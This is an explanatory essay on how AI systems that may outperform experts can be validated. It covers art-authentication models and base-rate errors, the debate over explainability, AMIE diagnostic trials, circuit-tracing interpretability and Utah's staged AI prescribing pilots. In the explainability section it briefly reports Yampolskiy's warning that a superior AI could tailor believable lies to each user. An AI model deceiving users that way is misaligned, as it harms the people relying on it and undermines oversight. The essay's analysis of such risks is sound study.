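Facial recognition networks are trained to match photographs of the same person despite differences in age, angle and lighting, so they learn to ignore the kind of detail that distinguishes one painter from another. In *Two A.I. Models Produced Different Results When Authenticating a Raphael Painting*, Art Recognition's chief executive, Popovici, put this objection to Ugail, who acknowledged that "there is a point here" and said his team had not tested Madonnas by other painters or known copies. This gap is serious because, if copies also score about 95%, the result is no evidence that Raphael painted the work.

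The Bradford group later built a second model that examines how a picture is painted. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you* reports that the model used 49 accepted Raphaels and 49 works by other artists, and reached 98% accuracy on its validation task. The model also picked out the face of Joseph in the *Madonna della Rosa* as different from the rest of that painting, which scholars already suspected was partly by Raphael's assistants. Art Recognition's *Raphael* objects that 49 images are too few and that the comparison group contained no imitation Madonnas. The second objection matters more, because a model can be very good at telling Raphael from other well-known painters and still accept a copy of a Raphael. But Art Recognition is a competitor, and its own 85% does not settle the question either.

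### A Caravaggio and two Van Eycks

Holland reports broad agreement that Caravaggio painted two of the three known versions of *The Lute Player*, the ones in the Hermitage and the Wildenstein Collection, and that the third, from Badminton House in England, is a copy. In September 2025, Art Recognition's model gave the Badminton House version a score of 85.7% in favour of Caravaggio. It rated the Wildenstein version as probably a copy, though less confidently. If the model is right, art historians are wrong about both pictures. That would also be a reason to doubt their judgement of the other Caravaggios, which the company relied on to train the model.

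In February 2026, the company announced results for two nearly identical panels of Saint Francis receiving the stigmata, long attributed to Jan van Eyck. *AI on Van Eyck* (Busiakiewicz, 2026) quotes *The Guardian*'s report that the model's results were "91% negative" for the Philadelphia version and "86% negative" for the Turin version. Till-Holger Borchert, a leading Van Eyck scholar, thought this supported the view that both came from the painter's studio. Gallerix's *Artificial intelligence casts doubt on Jan van Eyck's authorship* reports that another art historian, Maximiliaan Martens, objected that about 25 surviving paintings are too few to train a model, and that the company had neither published its method in a peer-reviewed journal nor involved Van Eyck specialists.

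Popovici's earlier statements support Martens on the first point. In 2023 she wrote that a training set should typically include at least 100 authentic works and that a smaller one "should raise a red flag". She also told Artnet News that Vermeer's 30 or so paintings were not enough. Paint and Painting's *AI challenges attribution of two Van Eyck panels* reports that the Van Eyck model rated the undisputed *Arnolfini Portrait* 89% authentic. This result covers only one painting and would mean very little if the portrait was in the training set.

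### Why a score is not the probability of authorship

The 85.7% is the model's score for the picture, not the chance that Caravaggio painted it. Journalists also confuse scores with accuracy, which is how often a model is right over many paintings. The Batch's *Seeing Through Forgeries*, for example, says that Art Recognition determined "with 91.78 percent accuracy" that Rubens did not paint *Samson and Delilah*, but that figure was the model's score for this one painting.

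Even a model with a well-established accuracy can be wrong about most of the paintings it accepts. Suppose owners submit 1,000 paintings, of which 50 (5%) are genuine, and the model is right 90% of the time on both genuine and other works. It accepts 45 of the genuine paintings. It also accepts 95 of the 950 others, so only 45 of the 140 accepted paintings are genuine:

$$P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx 0.32$$

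A rejection is much more reliable here, because 855 of the 860 rejected paintings really are by someone else.

The same reasoning applies to an individual score. Suppose a developer has checked the model on a test set that was half genuine, and about 86% of the works that scored near 0.86 were authentic. If *s* is the score and π is the share of genuine works among comparable paintings, the odds that a new painting is genuine are:

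$$\text{odds}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

For the score of 0.857 and a share of 5%, this gives 6 × 1/19, or about 0.32, which is a probability of 24%. The chance that a painting is genuine then varies widely with the share:

| Genuine share of comparable works | Chance it is genuine after a score of 85.7% in favour | Chance it is genuine after a score of 91% against |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 0.5% |
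| 20% | 60% | 2% |
| 50% | 86% | 9% |
| 95% | 99% | 65% |

The last row could fit a museum painting with strong documentation, which would probably still be genuine even after a score of 91% against. An unsigned picture from an attic belongs nearer the first row. Nobody knows what share of the works sent to authentication companies are genuine, but it may well be low, since Holland reports that Art Recognition's customers are often owners hoping to sell under-researched paintings they have inherited.

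These calculations also assume that the model does as well on submitted works as on its test set. Schaerf and colleagues' best Van Gogh classifier identified only 52.7% of imitations. If the 950 other paintings in the example were all imitations of that quality, and the model identified the same share of them, only about 9% of the paintings it accepted would be genuine.

Other evidence helps by raising the share of genuine works among the paintings the model assesses. If pigment analysis first eliminated 800 of the 950 paintings that aren't genuine, 50 genuine works and 150 others would remain, and 75% of those the model accepted would be genuine. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the other paintings that pass pigment analysis are often by the artist's pupils and are the hardest for a model to distinguish from genuine works.

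Some researchers avoid this confusion in how they describe their results. *Using machine learning to distinguish between authentic and imitation Jackson Pollock poured paintings* (2024) presents a model that was 98.9% accurate, but calls its output a "Pollock Matching Factor" and treats a high value as necessary but not sufficient for authenticity, because computer-generated fractal patterns can also score highly. *Verification of historical sketches via one-class learning on compact feature representations* (2026) borrows the practice of measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately from fingerprint and face checks. A buyer needs both rates, as the Van Gogh classifier's trouble with imitations shows.

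### What the critics and the company want

The art historian Sharon Hecker told Holland that outsiders should be able to repeat an analysis with the same dataset and get the same result. They cannot do this while companies keep their models and data private. She also argues that authentication depends on knowledge of the workshop, the materials, and the painting's condition and restoration. An artist, she adds, might simply paint differently one day. The rejected *Head of a Young Man* may be an example of such a change. Hecker would let AI flag a painting for conventional research, preferably in a university laboratory without a large commercial interest.

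Popovici admitted to Holland that her company cannot always tell why a model gives a painting a particular score. She offers the models as one tool among several and points out that human experts make mistakes too. Many of them approved the paintings of Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger who went to prison for fraud. Her company's models gave the Beltracchi paintings it tested a high probability of being fake.

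Known forgeries are useful test cases because the true maker is certain. However, Artnet News reports that Popovici trained her first model on known Beltracchi fakes before testing it on other fakes by him, which is easier than catching a forger whose pictures are missing from the training data. The company's success with a Van Gogh painting in Oslo is better supported. Its model rated the painting 97% likely to be genuine, and museum experts later accepted it after studying its materials and the artist's letters.

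After the dispute over the Tondo, Art Recognition published its Raphael dataset. Anyone can now check which works the company counted as genuine and train another model on them, which partly meets Hecker's demand. To repeat the company's analysis exactly, they would also need its model.

The company has also worked with a critic, the art historian Niels Büttner. According to Art Recognition's *Anthony van Dyck's Portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán*, he checked the works used to train a Van Dyck model, and both he and the model (with a score of 79%) rejected a disputed portrait. Involving him probably improved the dataset, but because the model learned from works he had approved, its result is not independent of his opinion.

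The claim to be only one tool is also hard to reconcile with how the art market has used the results. In late 2024, a Swiss auction house cited the company's research when it sold three works. One, a watercolour attributed to Marianne von Werefkin, sold for 15,000 Swiss francs. Popovici told Holland that there was little other evidence for the attribution, so the buyer depended heavily on the score.

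### Guidelines written by a seller

When Popovici called for "rigorous scientific standards" in 2023, We Wealth's *Authenticity in Art* replied that buyers would need to know what these were. Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues answered in 2025 with *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication*, a set of voluntary guidelines that Art Recognition developed and wrote with the Center for Art Law, a New York non-profit. Another co-author, Noah Charney, had earlier reported one of the company's results in *The Art Newspaper*. His article, *Can AI shed new light on how much of The Polish Rider* (Charney, 2024), said that the model had found changes by 19th-century restorers to the horse's legs in that painting, which is attributed to Rembrandt.

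The guidelines ask developers to disclose the type of model, the number of genuine and other works in the training data, any gaps in that data, and the experts they consulted. The comparison works should include good imitations, workshop pieces and forgeries. Qualified outsiders should vet a system before anyone relies on it, and nobody should present a score, however high, as definitive evidence. These are good rules, and the Bradford announcement would have broken several of them.

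The guidelines also suit the company that developed them. For example, they require models designed specifically for authentication, which excludes Bradford's face comparison but not Art Recognition's products. Companies may keep commercial secrets as long as they reveal enough for "meaningful scrutiny", which is less than Hecker wants. The guidelines also require that users can understand how and why a model reached its conclusion. Popovici's admission suggests that her own company cannot always meet this requirement. The heat maps that the guidelines recommend have the same limits as those for X-rays.

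Under the guidelines, developers should also report *precision*, the share of accepted works that are genuine, but this figure depends on how much of the test set is genuine. In the example of the 1,000 paintings, precision was 32%, but the same model would have a precision of 90% on a test set that was half genuine. A company could follow the guidelines and advertise the 90%. The glossary calls a confidence score a "calibrated prediction" that aims to reflect the real-world likelihood of authenticity. To show that a score does this, a company would need to know what share of the paintings submitted by customers is genuine.

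### An explainable Rembrandt model

In *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine*, Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) tried to build a model that art historians could question. They gathered 311 Rembrandts and 1,014 other works from public sources and the websites of 102 museums and collections, according to Pace's *Il quadro trovato in una soffitta nel Maine è davvero di Rembrandt?* (2026). Múlt-kor's *Mesterséges intelligencia segíthet megkülönböztetni Rembrandt műveit tanítványai festményeitől* (2026) reports that the other works included 158 paintings by Rembrandt's pupils and 223 by his teachers and contemporaries.

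The network classified 183 of 200 unseen paintings correctly, or 91.5%. If the test set had the same mix as the whole collection, a program that always answered "not Rembrandt" would have been right about 77% of the time. When the researchers let the network skip uncertain cases, about one in six, its accuracy on the rest rose to 95.8%. This implies error rates of roughly 30% on the skipped paintings and 4% on the others. A museum could therefore use the network's uncertainty to decide which paintings need more research.

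The overall accuracy still overstates the model's ability, because some of the comparison works were easy. The model confidently rejected paintings by Delacroix, Raphael and Jan van Eyck, whose work no curator would confuse with Rembrandt's. It had most trouble with Rembrandt's pupils, who are the main alternative in real disputes. Colizzi and Soares da Costa (2026) set a harder task by asking models to choose among 16 painters of Rembrandt's school, and the best model was right about 72% of the time.

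The Rembrandt model produces heat maps, and the researchers also covered parts of a picture to see how the score changed. In a portrait of a man in a feathered hat, half of the most influential points were on the face and eyes. This fits the view that Rembrandt usually painted faces himself, even when assistants did other parts. Covering the feather raised the score, so the researchers suggest that historians ask whether a pupil painted it.

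The covering test is good evidence that the feather lowered the score, but weaker evidence about who painted the feather. Feathers may be more common in the comparison works than in the Rembrandts. An X-ray or a close look at the paint could help determine whether the lower score reflects a different painter or only this difference in subject matter. The heat map is useful because it shows where to look, as heat maps did for the researchers who found the markers on chest X-rays.

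One of the researchers, Arthur Wheelock, was a curator at the National Gallery of Art in Washington for more than four decades. He judged 186 of the pictures without seeing the model's scores and agreed with the museum catalogues 98.3% of the time. The model's attributions matched his for 86.6% of them. Múlt-kor reports that the researchers do not claim to have outperformed human experts. Wheelock's 98.3% does not show how accurate he is, because a Rembrandt specialist would recognise many of these paintings and remember how museums catalogue them. A fair comparison would need pictures new to both him and the model.

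The researchers also tested a portrait of a girl that was found in an attic in Maine and sold for $1.41 million in 2024. It scored 84.7% for Rembrandt, and they say considerable uncertainty remains. Philip LeDuc, another member of the team, describes such results as statistical observations for experts to weigh alongside historical research, X-rays and material tests.

### Known answers from student painters

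Another team, led from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, used training data in which the painter of each work was known. The data came from 25 paintings by nine art students, who all worked from the same photograph of lilies so that a model could not tell them apart by subject.

Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve researchers using AI at hair-width scale* (2026) explains that the researchers scan a painting's surface to map ridges and grooves as narrow as a single bristle. Their method, PATCH, compares pieces of the painting about one centimetre across, links them in a network by how similar their textures are, and looks for signs of one painter or several.

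Andrew Van Horn's team applied their method to two paintings by El Greco. It identified *Christ on the Cross with Landscape*, which scholars consider entirely his, as the work of one artist. It also identified *The Baptism of Christ* as largely the work of one artist, although art historians believe that El Greco's son and other assistants finished it after his death in 1614. Van Horn suggests that differences within the painting may come from different brushes or from El Greco's ageing hands.

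Testing on the students' paintings provides known answers but introduces a severe distribution shift. Two students with different habits may be much easier to tell apart than a father and son who used the same materials in one workshop. Mark Hamilton, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Scientific American (*Did AI just solve the mystery of one of El Greco's most enigmatic paintings?*) that he would be cautious about the predictions because the team had not validated the method on old paintings with known authorship. A model that could not distinguish the painters in a Renaissance workshop would also classify both El Grecos as uniform, even if several people had painted them. A good next test would be a painting from the period that documents show several people worked on.

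### Checking the human experts

Art historians provide the labels, so Hecker's demand for replication applies to them too. If experts have mislabelled 5% of the paintings in a test set, a model that always identified the true painter would score 95%, while one that matched every expert label, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

Some scholars have begun to repeat human attributions. In *The attribution of two portraits of Rembrandt revisited*, Rulkens, Peels and colleagues (2025) revisited a 1998–99 study of two similar portraits in The Hague and Nuremberg and asked again whether Rembrandt had painted each of them. This can show how much a conclusion depends on who reached it. If two teams disagree, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, they may share the same mistaken assumptions.

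A related dissertation, *Rembrandt and Rubens Revisited* (2026), considers how structured methods for reaching consensus could make attribution more transparent and collective. For instance, ten specialists could each record a judgement and their reasons before discussing a painting. If eight accepted it as genuine, developers could train a model on the 80% agreement instead of the label "genuine", and buyers would know that two specialists had doubts.

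Physical evidence is the nearest equivalent to a biopsy, but it is better at ruling an artist out than at confirming one. *17th-century copies of a 15th-century early Netherlandish painting* (2026) used technical and historical research to show that two copies of a work attributed to Petrus Christus were made some two centuries after his time. The Rijksmuseum investigated *Vision of Zacharias in the Temple* and now attributes it to Rembrandt. Otis (2026) reports that its pigments matched those in accepted Rembrandts and that its panel came from a tree felled between 1625 and 1640, which fits the date of 1633 on the painting. But a pupil in his studio could have used the same paint and wood, so the museum's decision still involved a judgement about style and quality.

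In medicine, the correct diagnosis may be known a week after the scan, and a hospital can check a classifier against thousands of such results. New evidence about a 400-year-old painting might never turn up. When it does, it often comes from an archive, which AI can also help search. *Tracing Nazi-seized artworks using Gemini 4* (Breen, 2026) describes how the language model GPT-6.2 Astra identified the unknown author of an 1808 sketchbook with scenes from the North American fur trade. Akhbaar24's *لغز عمره 200 عام حلّه الـAI في 20 دقيقة* reports that the identification took 20 minutes and relied on historical archives. Historians can check this attribution against the records without knowing how the model works.

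## What can be required of systems that outperform experts

Historians could check who made the 1808 sketchbook because they could read the archives themselves. If an AI system outperforms every expert at a task and disagrees with them, nobody can check its work to see who is right.

Most transparency requirements still work when a system outperforms experts. A company can document its data and tests without understanding the system, and a hospital can still tell patients that software read their films. Some robustness requirements also still work, since anyone can check whether the same patient gets the same score on two scanners. Explainability is harder to require because somebody must be able to follow the explanation. Safety often relies on a doctor who can overrule the system, which helps only if the doctor is sometimes right when the system is wrong.

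### The duty to defer

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that black-box systems that outperform experts would put doctors under two conflicting obligations. A general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI scan should accept a specialist's reading, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. For the same reason, the specialist should accept the reading of an AI system that draws on even more knowledge and makes even fewer mistakes. But doctors should also make decisions together with their patients. This requires explaining how the facts of the case support a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor who defers to a black box cannot do.

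In Bjerring and Busch's main example, a network combines hundreds of facts about a patient called Mary and estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. Mary asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can only say that the network is usually right. In a second version, the network ranks the removal of both breasts far above the hormone treatment Mary would prefer. The doctor can discuss the side effects of each option but not why the hormone treatment ranks so low. Bjerring and Busch accept that other considerations, such as Mary's values, can override the duty to defer, but they do not try to resolve the conflict.

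They expect the reply that doctors already prescribe drugs nobody can explain. They answer that a doctor can at least describe who took part in the drug's trial and how it went, whereas a network's prediction might depend on a baffling mixture of coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. This comparison is unfair because it sets the drug's trial against the network's inner workings, which correspond to the drug's unknown mechanism. The trial corresponds to the network's validation study, which the doctor can also describe to Mary, including how many women with scores near 92% developed the cancer.

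The treatment version is harder to answer. If surgeons mostly operated on women who were otherwise healthy, the records would make surgery look more successful than it is, just as intensive care made asthma look protective. When Mary asks about the ranking, she is partly asking whether it contains this kind of error. The network's record at prediction cannot rule that out, so it does not oblige anyone to follow the network's advice on treatment.

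### Whether an explanation can be accurate and understandable

Bjerring and Busch's conflict would disappear if someone could explain the superior system. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions of a sufficiently advanced AI cannot be explained, because no explanation of them can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He accepts that simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, are explainable.

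His example is a network that approves or rejects loans using 100 facts about the applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and weight would be accurate but useless. One that gave only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the decision.

Yampolskiy supports this with a result about compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep all the relevant information, which makes it a kind of lossless compression. Any model and its input can be written as a string of *N* zeros and ones. There are 2ᴺ such strings, but fewer shorter ones:

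$$2^0+2^1+\dots+2^{N-1}=2^N-1$$

No method can shorten every string without giving two of them the same short version. This proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that a trained network's decisions are among them. Networks work because their data contain regularities, so their decisions are far from random.

The bigger weakness is the demand for 100% accuracy. Yampolskiy treats an explanation that omits something as inaccurate, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that the system would have approved the same application with an income £3,000 higher. Anyone with access to the system can confirm this by rerunning the application with the higher income. The statement is completely true and easy to understand, although it ignores the other 99 facts. It is enough for an applicant who wants to know how to succeed next year. A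 regulator who suspects that the system penalises certain neighbourhoods needs different information, such as the effect of changing the address on thousands of applications.

In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar also thinks explanations may never catch up with growing models, but finds this less worrying than it seems, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are wrong.

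In his other main argument, Yampolskiy compares an ideal explanation to a proof. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. But some proofs are too long for anyone to read, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about numbers are unprovable. These limits matter little in medicine, where doctors justify a treatment with evidence that it will probably work and almost never have a proof. Even in mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no person could read.

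A weaker version of Yampolskiy's claim is plausible. If Mary's risk depends on hundreds of interacting facts, any short explanation will leave out most of what produced the 92%. How often this happens depends on the system and the disease, and no theorem can settle it. Yampolskiy also warns that an AI much cleverer than its users could tailor believable lies to each of them. A convincing explanation from such a system would be poor evidence that its answer was right.

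### How far diagnostic systems match doctors

AI has outperformed specialists on some narrow tasks for years. Networks can identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. Bjerring and Busch cite a 2018 system that made the wrong referral for 5.5% of patients with eye disease, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists. The gap shrank considerably when the specialists could also use the patients' histories and clinical notes. Whether a doctor should defer to the system therefore depends on what information the doctor has that the system lacks.

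Some of the most favourable results for AI in whole consultations come from tests with simulated patients. AMIE, a Google system based on a language model, questions patients and proposes diagnoses and treatment. *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* (Zohny, 2025) describes a blinded comparison of AMIE with primary care physicians over three simulated visits. Between 89% and 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed clinical guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% of the physicians'. The reviewers said they would want AMIE's plan for themselves or their families in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%.

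AMIE and doctors were more evenly matched with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one. Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended and determined each patient's diagnosis. The right diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, among its first three suggestions in 75% and at the top in 56%.

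Doctors who did not know which plans were AMIE's and which were the physicians' rated the diagnoses of both about equally. They found no significant difference in the safety of the plans, but considered the physicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had only a text chat, while the physicians saw the patients and in most cases had AMIE's transcript. However, the study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, so it did not cover some of the hardest cases. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and newer models may do better.

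### Grading a better judge

Most tests of diagnostic systems compare their answers with those of experts. As with mislabelled paintings, this penalises a system for being right where the experts are wrong. Suppose experts label films as pneumonia or not, and are right 90% of the time. Three systems could then score as follows:

| System | Films it gets right | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
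| Copies the experts exactly | 90% | 100% |
| Repeats most of their mistakes | 92% | 98% |
| Makes its own, rarer mistakes | 96% | 87% |

The best system, in the last row, disagrees with the experts on nearly all the films they get wrong, but it also makes a few mistakes on films they get right. The first two rows are realistic because a network trained on expert labels tends to learn the experts' habits.

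Later outcomes are a better standard, which is why Brodeur and colleagues waited eight weeks. But 52 of their 98 final diagnoses had no supporting test. Many urgent care complaints go away by themselves, so the record contains only what the physician thought at the time. Most physicians could also read AMIE's list before making their diagnosis, though 16 of the 60 who returned a survey said they had not read it. Some of AMIE's apparent accuracy could therefore come from its influence on their diagnoses. AMIE did slightly better on the untested diagnoses, which is consistent with such influence, but those complaints may also have been simpler.

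A hospital could learn more by ordering a definitive test whenever the system and the doctor disagree. It could also test a random sample of the cases in which they agree, to catch mistakes that both make. For treatments, it needs a randomised trial. For paintings, decisive evidence may never turn up, so a model could surpass every art historian without anyone being able to show it.

### Reading a model's internal states

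If outcomes arrive too late, as they would for Mary, people need a way to examine the system's judgement beforehand. Its written reasoning may omit what decided the answer, and might not always be available. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) warns that models write out their reasoning on hard problems because they currently need to, and that future designs could reason internally, in a form nobody can read.

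In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to read a model's internal calculation directly. They applied *circuit tracing* to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 was wrong. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model. Many of this network's units, called features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as a disease or a word. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features activated which others. They then suppressed or boosted features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

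One prompt described a woman 30 weeks into pregnancy with pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model had to choose one further symptom to ask about, and its answer was visual disturbances. Neither the prompt nor the answer named a disease, but features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model, along with features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, its answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder.

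The researchers found similar planning in verse. They gave the model a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

This is much better evidence than a saliency map. It indicates which diagnosis the model represented internally, and the suppression test confirms that the diagnosis affected the question. But the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only part of the calculation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours. The method also left out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, but Anthropic extended it to cover this later in 2025, and released tools for tracing publicly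 available models.

People also have to work out what each feature means. The researchers could recognise pre-eclampsia because doctors already have a name for it. A system that outperforms doctors may rely on patterns that doctors have not named.

### Teaching experts the machine's concepts

Experts might be able to learn such patterns. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They searched its internal states for patterns that distinguished positions where it chose a particular plan from similar ones where it did not. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

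Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's move more often the second time, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The experiment had few players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from learning to guess which moves the program tends to choose. But it suggests that people can learn from a superior system even if nobody can put what they learn into words.

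A medical version of the chess experiment might show radiologists films of early tumours that a network detects and they miss, until they begin to recognise such tumours themselves. This would be riskier than the chess experiment because a diagnosis, unlike the result of a chess game, can be uncertain, and the network may rely on irrelevant features such as a metal marker in the corner of a film. Researchers would have to check that a pattern predicts disease at other hospitals before teaching it. Otherwise, they might train radiologists to use a shortcut.

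### Answers that doctors can check

Doctors do not need to share a system's concepts if they can check its answer in another way. Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A system might suggest a rare inherited disease that no doctor had thought of, and a genetic test could then confirm or exclude it, regardless of how the system produced the suggestion. Many diagnoses can be checked this way, but forecasts cannot, since no test can confirm that Mary's risk is 92%.

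AMIE supports its recommendations with links to clinical guidelines. When it advised on a suspected adrenal tumour, for example, it cited a guideline from NICE, the body that issues health guidance in England. Zohny thinks these links may deserve more weight than AMIE's visible reasoning because doctors can verify them. However, guidelines record what experts currently believe, so if AMIE's advice ever became better than theirs, it could not support its best advice with a citation.

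Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, check decision rules earlier, before anyone runs them. Their software sorts genetic variants with an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that applies decides the outcome. Labels on each rule show the kind of evidence it uses, such as how common a variant is in the population. A program checks these labels and rejects a rule that, for instance, uses evidence about a whole gene to judge a single variant. One set of rules selected 55 variants that might cause disease from about 5.6 million in a standard test dataset, and a geneticist can see exactly which rule selected each one.

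An AI could write such rules, and the same program would check them. The program would check only the kind of evidence, so a rule could pass and still be wrong. It also could not check knowledge that the AI cannot express as rules, which may be what makes the AI better than the experts.

### Autonomy in stages

When nobody can check how a system reaches its answers, a regulator can still restrict what it does until it has built up a record. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. It can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and does not handle severe acne. An earlier pilot lets an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions for 192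 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Both reduce human review step by step:

| Review by a physician | New acne prescriptions | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Afterwards | Daily, in a stage that runs to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
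| Samples only | Weekly | At random |

If the physicians find no serious error in the first 100 acne patients, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 3%, and finding none in 500 patients would lower this limit to about 0.6%. Sampling is a much weaker check, because if the AI made a serious error in 1% of cases and a physician read 25 prescriptions a week, each week's sample would have only a 22% chance of including one.

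These figures count only errors that the physician recognises, so they have the same grading problem. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. In the remaining cases, either side could have been wrong. Utah likewise plans to look at how often the AI and physicians agree on the renewals. A better test would be to ask acne patients a few months later whether their skin had improved, and compare them with patients who saw a doctor.

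In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the state's renewal pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal and the AI had to prove consistently safe before the next stage could begin (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is a fair defence of the first stage, but it does not address the later ones, in which the AI acts before a doctor reviews the renewal. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

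Utah can waive only its own rules. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the waiver is not an endorsement, and it leaves patients free to seek legal remedies if the AI physically harms them.

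A system's record also applies only to the version that produced it. Halfway through the AMIE study, after 50 chats, the researchers switched to a faster Gemini model because the first responded too slowly. They expected little loss of quality, and the supervising doctors continued to watch every chat. If a company made the same change once physicians were reading only weekly samples, the new model would start with autonomy granted on the basis of the old model's record, unless the regulator sent it back to the first stage.
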